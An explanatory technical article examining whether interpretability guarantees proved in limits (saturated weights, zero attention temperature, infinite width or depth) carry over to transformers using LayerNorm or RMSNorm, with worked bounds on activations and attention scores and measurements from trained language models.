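# Do interpretability guarantees proved in a limit hold for networks with LayerNorm or RMSNorm?

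## Guarantees proved in a limit, and what normalisation does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network works internally, including what each component does and the steps by which it does it. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers transform each token's vector separately.

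An interpretability guarantee is a proved statement about a network's computation that covers every input in a stated set. This is stronger than the usual finding, which researchers establish by running the network on examples and recording what happens. A guarantee may concern which token an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) weights most heavily. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a head that "always attends most to the subject token". They compute proofs of such claims, called certificates, that hold at every point within a small distance of a given input.

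Other guarantees equate part of a network with a short program. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) built a circuit, a small subset of a model's components, that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and proved that its choice matches a symbolic program's on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani also proved that shifting every coordinate of the circuit's final vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice. Both proofs cover a circuit built and calibrated for the purpose, not the original model.

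Interpretability findings based only on examples can fail on inputs very similar to those examples. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a short list of readable features. They searched for single-word synonym swaps that would change which twenty features were most active in GPT-2. The swaps reduced the overlap between the original and new sets to 0.37 on average across layers, where 1 means the sets are identical. Part of this change reflects the fragility of GPT-2 itself, since such swaps changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a similar problem in vision models, where circuits selected on sampled inputs no longer matched the model after tiny perturbations.

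The proofs just described apply to bounded sets and to weights of a fixed size. Many other theorems are limit guarantees, meaning that they hold exactly only as some quantity goes to infinity or zero. That quantity may be the input length, a constant that multiplies all the weights (which yields the saturated network), or the attention temperature.

### Softmax, temperature and the use of limits

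An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score of token i for token j is the scaled product

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

where dₕ is the number of coordinates in the head's queries and keys. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ / τ)

The head outputs the average of the value vectors under these weights. The temperature τ is 1 in a standard transformer once the scores include the division by √dₕ. At temperature 1, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.1, the highest-scoring token gets 0.99995. As τ goes to zero, softmax becomes argmax and the head copies only the value of the highest-scoring token, which is called hard attention.

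Lowering the temperature tenfold has the same effect as multiplying every score by ten, so longer query or key vectors and larger weight matrices also sharpen attention. None of this changes which token scores highest, but in the zero-temperature limit the other tokens contribute nothing.

An attention head is much easier to describe at zero temperature. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) proves that in this limit, with the keys held fixed, attention divides the space of possible queries into convex polyhedra, at most one for each token. Every query inside a given polyhedron returns the same value vector, so one can count the polyhedra and describe the head by listing which token it copies in each. At any positive temperature, the output changes smoothly as the query moves, and the standard methods for counting flat regions do not apply directly.

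Feed-forward layers gain in the same way. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, already consists of two straight pieces. GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, approaches ReLU as its inputs grow. GELU(1) is 0.84 where ReLU(1) is 1, while GELU(10)/10 equals 1 to twenty decimal places. Hadad and colleagues note that when a network and the property being checked are both piecewise linear, a verifier can determine exactly whether the property holds. With smooth parts, it often has to use bounds that allow for approximation error.

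Su and Liu leave LayerNorm and RMSNorm out of their exact model. Both operations divide by a square root that depends on the input, so in general neither is piecewise linear. Nearly every language model uses one of them. Both also control the size of layers' input vectors, and some limit theorems send that size to infinity.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to speed up training. In a transformer it acts on one token's vector at a time. Let x be that vector, μ the mean of its coordinates and σ² their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Then

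LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

The gain γ and the bias β are learned, and each has one number per coordinate. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and its default in PyTorch's LayerNorm is 0.00001.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper operation without the subtraction of the mean. Writing m for the average of the squared coordinates,

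RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / √(m + ε)

There is no bias. The default ε in PyTorch's *RMSNorm* is smaller, about 0.0000001 for the usual 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

The vector (1, 3, 3, 9) has length 10 and mean 4. Subtracting the mean leaves (−3, −1, −1, 5). The squares of these coordinates average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. With gain 1, bias 0 and ε ignored, LayerNorm returns (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67). RMSNorm uses the original coordinates, whose squares average 25, so it divides by 5 and returns (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.8). Both outputs have length 2, the square root of the number of coordinates.

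Multiplying the input by 1,000 changes neither output. Dividing it by 1,000 reduces the variance to 0.000009, less than the default ε, so ε shortens LayerNorm's output from length 2 to 1.38. Doubling the first entry of the gain γ in the LayerNorm example also changes the length, from 2 to 2.65.

In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe LayerNorm, before gain and bias, as an operation that removes the part of a vector along (1, 1, …, 1), scales what is left to length 1, and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. RMSNorm skips the removal, so the two give the same result for any vector whose mean is zero. In the seven language models that Gupta and colleagues examined, the vectors had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1) before normalisation.

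### Where the operation sits

Each attention or feed-forward layer F adds its output to the vector it started from. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compare two places for the normalisation:

post-norm: x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(LayerNorm(x))

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, so every vector passed from one layer to the next has just gone through LayerNorm. Pre-norm later became the common choice. In a pre-norm network, each layer takes as input a normalised copy of the residual stream, the running sum x. The residual stream itself is not normalised until a final LayerNorm before the prediction.

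A pre-norm transformer therefore holds two vectors of very different length at the same point. Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven GPT- and Llama-type models and recorded vectors before and after each normalisation. The residual stream vectors grew longer with depth, most in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. After normalisation, the lengths stayed fairly steady, and their spread was 10 to 100 times smaller than before.

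That growth is consistent with theory. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the size of the residual stream in a pre-norm model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The bound rises exponentially with the number of blocks, but only linearly for a variant that also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the stream. *Peri-LN* (2025), named after that variant, contrasts exponential growth of variance under pre-norm with a mostly constant variance under post-norm. A theorem about a very long residual stream vector may therefore describe a state that a pre-norm model approaches, even though no layer ever receives a vector of that length.

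The placement of normalisation also determines which weights' scale affects the output. Ba and colleagues point out that if only the input is normalised, before the weight matrix is applied, the output still depends on the size of the weights. Pre-norm layers work this way. Multiplying the query matrix by ten makes the attention scores ten times larger, even though LayerNorm has fixed the length of the input vector.

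Query-key normalisation closes that particular route. It applies a further normalisation, usually RMSNorm, to each query and key after the matrix multiplication and before the dot product:

sᵢⱼ = RMSNorm(qᵢ) · RMSNorm(kⱼ) / √dₕ

*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that in common implementations each token and head has its own divisor, while all heads in a layer share one gain vector for queries and one for keys. Before the gain is applied, each query and key has length √dₕ. The learned gains then set the scale of the attention scores, and *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) emphasises that training can still raise that scale.

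Query-key normalisation removes a model's freedom to set attention sharpness token by token. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that, without it, a query's length multiplies its whole row of scores and so works as an inverse temperature for that one token. Similarly, a long key amplifies one token's scores across all queries. To test whether models rely on key lengths, they swapped them between sequences in models of 190 million parameters. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with query-key normalisation. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 both use query-key normalisation, so the sharpness argument in a given proof may apply to one recent model and not to another.

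### A property that needs a long vector

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is w · x − 100, where w has length 1, and the neuron fires when this number is positive. We can prove that, for long enough inputs, the neuron fires whenever x points within 60 degrees of w. Within 60 degrees, w · x is at least half the length of x, so the claim holds for every x longer than 200. At length 1,000, the pre-activation is at least 400.

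If the neuron is in a layer of width 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and sits behind a normalisation with gain 1 and no bias, every input has length √768, or about 27.7. The pre-activation then never exceeds −72.3, so the neuron never fires. The theorem is still true, but its description of the neuron is wrong for this network.

If the 100 is changed to 10, the claim holds for every x longer than 20. The normalised inputs are longer than that, so the limit theorem describes the neuron correctly. Keeping the 100 and making w ten times longer has the same effect. Knowing that a network uses normalisation is therefore not enough to tell whether the guarantee applies. One also has to find the finite size at which the limiting description becomes accurate and check whether the network's vectors and weights reach it.

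### Which inputs?

"The network's vectors" can mean three different collections. If we change the constant again, to 20, the neuron fires only if x points within about 44 degrees of w.

The worst-case set contains every vector that the normalisation formula allows. Kan and colleagues state that for LayerNorm this set is an ellipsoid centred on the bias, with widths set by the gain. For RMSNorm with gain 1, and ignoring ε, it is a sphere of radius 27.7. The sphere includes a vector in the direction of w, so the neuron can fire if every vector in the set counts as a possible input.

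The reachable set contains only the vectors that some token sequence produces at that layer. Hadad and colleagues similarly define a reachable activation space as all the activations that a stated set of inputs produces. In a language model with a maximum text length, this set is finite but too large to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. There may be no sequence that produces a vector within 44 degrees of w. The neuron would then be inactive on all possible text, but this could not be inferred from the normalisation formula.

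The activation distribution consists of the vectors that occur, with their frequencies, when the network runs on a specified body of text, such as the million Wikipedia tokens that Gupta and colleagues used. It shows how often the neuron fires on that text, but not what the neuron does on computer code or on a prompt written to make it fire.

Some studies use a set that matches none of these. Ladner and Althoff wanted to carry a whole region of inputs through the network to the layer of interest, but current verifiers cannot do this for a full language model. They instead took the convex hull of activations observed at that layer, which consists of those points and everything between them. Such a hull can contain vectors that no text produces and miss vectors that some untried text would produce.

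Every recorded vector is reachable, and every reachable vector belongs to the worst-case set. A proof over the worst-case set therefore covers all text, and a single recorded violation refutes a claim about all text. But a million tokens without a violation don't prove that the next prompt will be free of them, and a violation somewhere on the sphere doesn't necessarily refute the claim, because the network may never produce that vector.

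## Find the quantity that the theorem sends to infinity

Many guarantees proved in a limit are stated without a limit sign. The limit may be in a phrase such as "for sufficiently large weights", or in the choice of model. For example, a proof about hard attention assumes zero temperature, and a mean-field proof usually assumes infinitely many tokens. In theorems about transformers, the quantity that goes to infinity is usually the size of the input or the weights, the inverse temperature, the sequence length, or the network's width or depth.

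Input size is the simplest case, because normalisation prevents it from going to infinity for any layer that reads a normalised vector. The neuron that needed an input longer than 200 is one example. Infinite-width results about how networks extrapolate to very large inputs have the same problem.

### Weight size and the saturated network

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, define the saturated network as

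sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

wherever this limit exists. Every weight grows by the same factor c while x stays fixed. In the limit, sigmoids become step functions and softmax becomes hard attention, with tied tokens sharing the weight equally. Researchers can then analyse the network with the tools of formal language theory.

To see how LayerNorm affects this limit, we can count powers of c. A quantity has degree k if multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the quantity by cᵏ. A weight matrix raises the degree by 1. LayerNorm without its gain and bias resets the degree to 0, and the gain and bias then raise it to 1. In the first attention layer of a pre-norm transformer, ignoring ε and any query and key biases, the degrees are:

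embedding 1 → normalised embedding 0 → after gain and bias 1 → queries and keys 2 → attention scores 4

Doubling all the weights therefore multiplies these scores by 16. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 32, 16 and 0, and the top token's attention weight rises from 0.665 to 0.9999999. LayerNorm cancels the growth of the embeddings, but the gain and the query and key matrices come after it, so their growth still sharpens attention. Fixing the gain at 1 keeps the length of the layer's input constant, but the scores still have degree 2 in the weights, so attention can saturate even when activations are bounded.

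Query-key normalisation also cancels the growth of the query and key matrices, but its learned gains still give the scores degree 2. If those gains were fixed, the scores would have degree 0, and scaling the weights would never sharpen attention.

Merrill and colleagues prove the cancellation for a LayerNorm without ε. With ε, the cancellation is approximate, with a small error. If the variance before normalisation is 1 and ε is 0.00001, ε shortens the output by 0.0005%, and multiplying the preceding weights by ten reduces that error by a factor of 100. The cancellation also requires the scaled weights to produce the entire input to the normalisation. A pre-norm network adds a layer's output to the residual stream before the next LayerNorm, so scaling that layer's output matrix alone changes the layer's share of the sum.

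In a pre-norm transformer, the embedding has degree 1, while the output of an attention or feed-forward layer has degree 3 because the gain and two matrices each contribute a factor of c. As c grows, the layer outputs become much larger than the embedding in the residual stream, and later layers lose direct access to it. The saturated network therefore differs from the original in more than the replacement of softmax with hard attention. Merrill and colleagues avoid this mismatch by analysing a variant that applies LayerNorm to each layer's output before adding it to the stream, and they note that their argument does not work for post-norm. A theorem that scales only the query and key matrices also avoids the mismatch.

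Trained networks with normalisation can come fairly close to saturation. The same researchers multiplied the weights of four pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the outputs before and after. Over 100 sentences, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. For randomly initialised versions it was about 0, except for T5. Weights tend to grow during training, which would explain the difference. However, the similarity is averaged over whole layers, so any particular head may still be far from its limit.

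### Temperature, sequence length and width

Normalisation does not rule out the zero-temperature limit, because the scores are divided by τ after it. But a trained network has a fixed temperature, so the relevant quantity is the size of its score gaps. Su and Liu do not divide their scores by √dₕ, so ordinary attention corresponds to τ = √dₕ in their theorem, which is 8 rather than 1 for a head with 64 coordinates.

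Longer sequences spread softmax weight over more tokens, with or without normalisation. Whether normalisation matters to a theorem about sequence length depends on what the theorem claims. Some theorems limit the problems that transformers can solve as inputs grow longer, by comparing transformers with simple circuits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that its upper bounds of this kind still hold with LayerNorm. At constant numerical precision, a lookup table can replace LayerNorm, because LayerNorm acts on one token at a time and each token has finitely many possible values. At growing precision, circuits in the same class can compute the additions, divisions and square roots that LayerNorm uses.

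In other cases normalisation changes the outcome. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) builds transformers by hand for two tasks on strings of 0s and 1s: deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, and deciding whether the first symbol is a 1. Without LayerNorm, the difference between the network's "yes" and "no" outputs shrinks as the strings grow, and the prediction loss approaches 1 bit, the same as guessing. With ε = 0, LayerNorm rescales this difference to a fixed size, so the loss does not depend on length. With a positive ε, the loss still grows with length but stays lower than without LayerNorm.

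Normalisation often becomes simpler in theorems about infinite width. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) finds that with infinitely many heads, the mean and variance inside LayerNorm no longer vary between random initialisations. LayerNorm then subtracts one fixed number and divides by another. This is only approximate at finite width. For 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the variance typically differs by about 5% from draw to draw. Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the approximation may be worse for them.

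### Pointwise limits and exact statements

The saturated network is a pointwise limit. For each input there is a value of c beyond which the network stays within a chosen tolerance of its limit, but that value can depend on the input. In a uniform limit, one value of c works for all inputs.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by g. Multiplying the scores by c gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−cg)). For this weight to reach 0.99, c must be at least 4.6/g, which is 4.6 for a gap of 1 and 460 for a gap of 0.01. No single c is enough for every gap, but c = 46 works for all gaps of at least 0.1. Su and Liu's convergence result is likewise uniform over all queries whose margin is at least some fixed δ.

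Normalisation bounds the set of inputs, which some uniform limits require. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) compare attention over n tokens with attention over infinitely many. The difference shrinks at least as fast as C(R)/√n, uniformly over inputs of norm at most R. Normalisation makes R finite, but C(R) grows exponentially with R, and they note that the estimate loses practical value when R is large.

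Margins can still be arbitrarily small on a bounded set. If two queries on the sphere have different top-scoring tokens, any path between them on the sphere passes through a tie, and the margin approaches zero near the tie. Considering only the reachable set helps in principle, because that set is finite and so the largest of the individual thresholds works for every text. But the set is too large to search for that threshold, and the trained weights may fall far short of it.

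Limit theorems also often contain statements that are exact without any limit. Su and Liu prove that the token with the highest softmax weight is the same at every temperature. With scores 2, 1 and 0, the head therefore attends most to the first token at temperature 1. But it copies that token only in the limit, because at temperature 1 a third of the weight goes to the other tokens.

The answer can depend on the function that turns scores into weights. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) compares softmax with entmax, a family of alternatives that can assign a weight of exactly zero. Softmax only approaches the hard choice as the temperature falls to zero, while entmax reaches it at a positive temperature if its parameter α is above 1.

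### Infinite depth

Normalisation can change how token vectors behave as layers are added. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports experiments with a 24-layer model whose weight matrices met certain sign conditions. Without LayerNorm or feed-forward layers, and under one choice of signs, the token vectors shrank from layer to layer and seemed to approach zero. With both components and different signs, tokens in the deeper layers clustered in similar directions.

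Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study this clustering in a simplified model with attention and normalisation only. They treat the layer number as a continuous time t. Normalisation keeps each token's vector xᵢ at length 1, so the tokens move on a sphere:

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ)

The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and β is the inverse temperature. Pᵢ removes the component of the vector along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, which gives the most weight to those most similar to it.

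*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) states that in this model, in three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost every starting position, all the tokens converge to a single point as depth t goes to infinity. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the tokens all start in one hemisphere, their distance from the final point is at most Ce^(−λt), but C and λ depend on the starting positions, so the bound doesn't give a single depth at which the tokens are close to that point for every prompt.

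One special case gives concrete speeds. If n tokens start at right angles to one another, as random vectors in high dimensions nearly do, every pair has the same cosine similarity γ at all times. Geshkovski and colleagues derive an equation equivalent to

dγ/dt = 2(1 − γ)(1 + (n − 1)γ) / (n − 1 + exp(β(1 − γ)))

If each layer counts as one unit of time and there are 256 tokens, γ reaches 0.9 after about 5 layers when β is 5, 130 layers when β is 10, and 16,000 layers when β is 15. The theorem therefore holds whether the tokens in a model of a few dozen layers merge almost at once or barely move closer together.

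That equation describes post-norm. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, by Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, shows that in a pre-norm model a token's direction changes more slowly as its residual stream vector gets longer. In their model, that length eventually grows in proportion to depth, t. Once the tokens are close together, the variance of their directions falls roughly as e^(−2t) under post-norm but only as 1/t² under pre-norm. Going from 12 to 48 layers would divide the variance by about 10³¹ under post-norm and by 16 under pre-norm. These rates come from a model without feed-forward layers, and Karagodin and colleagues point out that the length grows only as √t in randomly initialised transformers.

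Tokens can also spend a long time in several clusters before merging. Geshkovski and colleagues passed a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights in every layer. The share of token pairs with nearly the same direction grew through the model's 24 layers, and kept growing when the researchers extended it to 48. Rigollet notes that multiple clusters are typical in practice.

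The single cluster depends on several assumptions that language models do not meet. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer its own random value matrix and scales its update by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. As L goes to infinity, the tokens follow a random process on the sphere, and two tokens can end up at opposite poles. With updates scaled by 1/L and near-identity weights, the limit is a deterministic flow. The infinite-depth limit therefore depends on how the updates shrink as layers are added.

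GPT-type models also use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) examines a conjecture that such tokens settle into two clusters under RMS normalisation. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) describes stable clusters that remain separate.

Training also affects clustering. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) proves that in a sufficiently deep, optimally trained network, tokens stay close to one clustered state except in a stretch of layers at each end. The width of these stretches does not depend on the network's depth. If together they span a few dozen layers, a model with only that many layers may never reach the clustered state. One has to measure the tokens' cosine similarities at a given layer of a real model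 to find out whether they have merged there.

### Classifying a theorem

The table lists what normalisation does to each limit and what to look up in the theorem or the network. For each limit, it is also worth checking whether it is pointwise or uniform, and whether the property of interest already holds exactly at finite size.

| What goes to infinity | Effect of normalisation | What to look up |
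|---|---|---|
| Input size | Blocks the limit for layers that read normalised vectors | The longest vector the layer can receive |
| Weight size | Cancels scaling just before it, but not scaling of gains and later matrices | Which weights the theorem scales; whether the network uses query-key normalisation |
| Inverse temperature | Leaves the limit open | The network's score gaps, in the theorem's units |
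| Sequence length | Preserves some circuit bounds; can enlarge a shrinking signal | The longest text; the value of ε |
| Width | Turns a varying divisor into a fixed one | Whether the theorem assumes random weights |
| Depth | Keeps directions on a sphere, where tokens may cluster | The number of layers, β, the attention mask, the placement of normalisation and the scaling of updates |

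## Work out which activations a normalised layer can produce

When a layer reads normalised vectors, the formula for LayerNorm or RMSNorm gives the maximum length of those vectors without any data. It also gives the largest possible pre-activation for each neuron and attention score for each head.

### The sphere and the ellipsoid

Let y be LayerNorm's output before the gain and bias, so that yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε). The squares of the numerators add up to dσ², so the squared length of y is

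‖y‖² = dσ² / (σ² + ε) ≤ d

RMSNorm has the same bound, with m in place of σ². In both cases, y lies on or inside a sphere of radius √d. It is almost exactly on the surface when σ² (or m) is much larger than ε, and well inside only when σ² (or m) is very small.

*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) measured the minimum length of vectors before normalisation, using 100 samples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. This minimum ranged from 0.2 to 60 across several models and tended to rise with depth. At width 768, a zero-mean vector of length 0.2 has a variance of 0.000052, so an ε of 0.00001 shortens the output by 8%. At width 4,096, the same ε shortens it by 30%. At length 60, the effect is negligible at either width. Short vectors also matter because normalisation amplifies small differences between them.

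LayerNorm's output coordinates add up to zero, which limits each of them a little further. Suppose one coordinate equals a. The other d − 1 coordinates then add up to −a, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives a²/(d − 1). All the squares together add up to at most d, so

a² + a²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |a| ≤ √(d − 1)

Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm does not force the normalised coordinates to have zero mean. Each can be at most √d in absolute value, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, and an input with a single non-zero coordinate reaches this bound when ε is 0. At width 768, the bound is 27.71, compared with 27.69 for LayerNorm.

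The gain and bias then stretch and shift the sphere. The final output z has coordinates zᵢ = γᵢyᵢ + βᵢ, so when no gain is zero it satisfies

Σᵢ ((zᵢ − βᵢ) / γᵢ)² ≤ d

This is the ellipsoid that Kan and colleagues describe, plus its interior to allow for ε. LayerNorm's outputs occupy only a flat slice through the ellipsoid's centre, because the terms (zᵢ − βᵢ)/γᵢ also sum to zero. A proof over the whole ellipsoid is still valid, but it covers some vectors LayerNorm cannot produce.

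Without a bias, the length of z is at most √d times the largest gain. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound. A bias β increases the bound by the length of β. The maximum length can be far above the usual length. Suppose a layer of width 768 uses RMSNorm with a gain of 3 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the rest. The layer maps a vector concentrated on the first coordinate to one of length 83, and a vector spread evenly over the coordinates to one of length 14.

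Trained gains are unequal within a layer. If they were equal, RMSNorm would leave a vector's direction unchanged, but Gupta and colleagues found that it turned vectors by 17 to 25 degrees on average in two Llama models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the gains also change systematically with depth in 16 language models, so the ellipsoid has to be computed separately for each normalisation in the network.

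### The largest pre-activation of a neuron

A neuron's pre-activation is w · z + b. Let u be the weight vector w with each coordinate multiplied by its gain, and let c = b + w · β. The pre-activation then equals u · y + c, and since y is no longer than √d,

c − √d ‖u‖ ≤ pre-activation ≤ c + √d ‖u‖

For LayerNorm, we can subtract the mean of u from each of its coordinates before taking the length, because the coordinates of y sum to zero. If all the coordinates of u are equal, this leaves the zero vector, and the neuron has the same pre-activation on every input. With ε = 0, the pre-activation reaches the ends of the interval when y points along u (after subtracting the mean, for LayerNorm) or in the opposite direction, so the normalisation formula alone can't give a tighter bound.

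At width 768, with ‖u‖ = 1 and c = 0, the interval runs from −27.7 to 27.7. If the directions of y were evenly spread, the squared length of 768 would be shared equally, on average, among 768 perpendicular directions. The squared pre-activation would then average 1, so the pre-activation's typical size would be 1, and the worst case is about 27.7 times that. This ratio is √d, so it rises to 64 at width 4,096.

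Under even spreading, a pre-activation above 5 would occur about once in four million tokens. The neuron from the first section, which fires only when w · x exceeds 20, would fire about once in 10¹²⁴ tokens. A verifier starting from this interval can prove that a neuron with c = −30 is always off, but it needs more information about the inputs to determine whether the same is true for c = −20.

### The largest attention score

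An attention score depends on two normalised vectors. Leaving out query and key biases, and including the gains in the query and key matrices, we can write it as

sᵢⱼ = yᵢᵀ M yⱼ / √dₕ

where M is the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. Let ‖M‖₂ be the spectral norm of M, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Both y vectors have length at most √d, so

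|sᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖M‖₂ d / √dₕ

Emadi (2026) derives this bound in *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, to keep scores from overflowing an 8-bit number format. Multiplying the spectral norm of the query matrix by that of the key matrix gives a looser bound. *GatePrune* (2025) uses another loose bound, based on M's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For a head with 64 coordinates, the Frobenius norm can be up to eight times the spectral norm.

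Many recent models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position. Rotation preserves length, so the bound from the two separate matrices still holds. The tighter bound may not hold, because the rotation comes between the two matrices and can change the spectral norm of their product. Emadi's empirical tests support the tighter bound for these models, but for a guarantee one should use the separate norms or recompute the tighter bound for every relative position.

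The gap between the worst case and the typical case is even larger for attention scores. Suppose d = 768, dₕ = 64, and M preserves length in 64 directions and maps the rest to zero. The bound is 96, but the typical score would be 1 if the two tokens' vectors were independent and evenly spread. If M instead keeps only one direction, the bound is still 96 but the typical score is 0.125. The bound also limits how sharply a head can attend to one token in a long input.

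Query-key normalisation gives a much smaller bound. Before the gains are applied, queries and keys have length at most √dₕ, so a score is at most √dₕ times the product of the largest query and key gains. With dₕ = 64 and gains of 1, the bound is 8, however large the entries of the query and key matrices are. Tao and colleagues prove that the score is also nearly insensitive to a query's length before this normalisation. Once that length is well above the range where ε matters, the sensitivity falls in inverse proportion to the cube of the length.

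### Measurements from trained models

Gupta and colleagues measured activation lengths on Wikipedia text before and after the normalisation that precedes attention. The table gives the average lengths, with the largest recorded length in brackets.

| Model | √d | Residual stream | After normalisation, gain and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.0 | 237 (7,186) | 21.4 (37.4) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.3 | 812 (5,962) | 6.7 (33.0) |
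| Pythia-6.9B | 64.0 | 216 (3,119) | 79.7 (133.6) |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.0 | 44.3 (3,288) | 26.2 (38.1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 12.1 (549) | 29.5 (46.2) |

In Llama-2-7B, the longest residual stream vector is 74 times the average length. After normalisation, the longest is 1.5 times the average. But the average length after normalisation is often far from √d, so substituting √d for the length of a layer's input is safe only after multiplying the gain into the next weight matrix. In Pythia-6.9B, using √d without this step would underestimate the longest input by half. In Llama-3-8B, normalisation makes the average vector longer.

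Vectors in real models are not evenly spread over all directions, although some averages match an even spread. At width 4,096, evenly spread vectors would make an average angle of 90 degrees with any fixed direction, with a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees. Gupta and colleagues measured the angle with (1, 1, …, 1) and found an average close to 90 degrees in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was 101 degrees. However, in two models of width 4,096, the standard deviation was far from 0.9 degrees. It was 1.7 degrees in GPT-J, about twice the predicted value, and 0.15 degrees in Llama-3-8B, about a sixth of it.

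Emadi tested the even-spreading prediction on the directions that affect attention. In Mistral-7B, the part of a normalised vector that the key matrices act on had a squared length 3.74 times the prediction in the first layer and about 1.4 times in the last eight, with a median of 1.54 over the whole model. Real vectors are therefore somewhat more aligned with the keys than random ones.

Even so, the scores stayed far below the worst case. If vectors were random and evenly spread, the chance that any score in Mistral-7B on a 1,024-token text exceeds 3.5% of the bound would be at most one in a million. For Llama-2-13B, Emadi used a limit of 3% of the bound, which was 65 times larger than necessary. The one-in-a-million figure is proved only for random vectors, so unlike the worst-case bound, it guarantees nothing about an unusual prompt.

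### Massive activations

In many language models, a few tokens have residual stream vectors that are far from evenly spread, because one or a few coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these coordinates massive activations. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items had massive activations in that position, and few had them elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also have them.

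Normalisation moves such a vector close to a corner of the worst-case set. Suppose a token in a model of width 4,096 has one coordinate of 3,000, and its other coordinates together have length 44. After RMSNorm with gain 1, the large coordinate is 63.99, just under the bound of 64. The other coordinates shrink to a combined length of 0.94, so tokens with the same spike end up with nearly the same vector. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens in Llama-2-7B had cosine similarities approaching 1.

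A neuron that reads the large coordinate can therefore come close to its worst case at the start of almost every text, which would be practically impossible if activations were spread evenly. Such a neuron needs a separate check on the first token, because an average over all tokens would hide what happens there.

A layer with a bounded input can still add thousands to a single coordinate, producing a massive activation. In Llama and Qwen models, each feed-forward layer multiplies two linear functions of its input. Sun and colleagues show that for some output coordinates the result is roughly λ(s · y)², where y is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a constant set by the weights. The largest possible value is λd, where d is the width. With λ = 1 and a width of 4,096, an input aligned with s gives 4,096, while an evenly spread one typically gives about 1.

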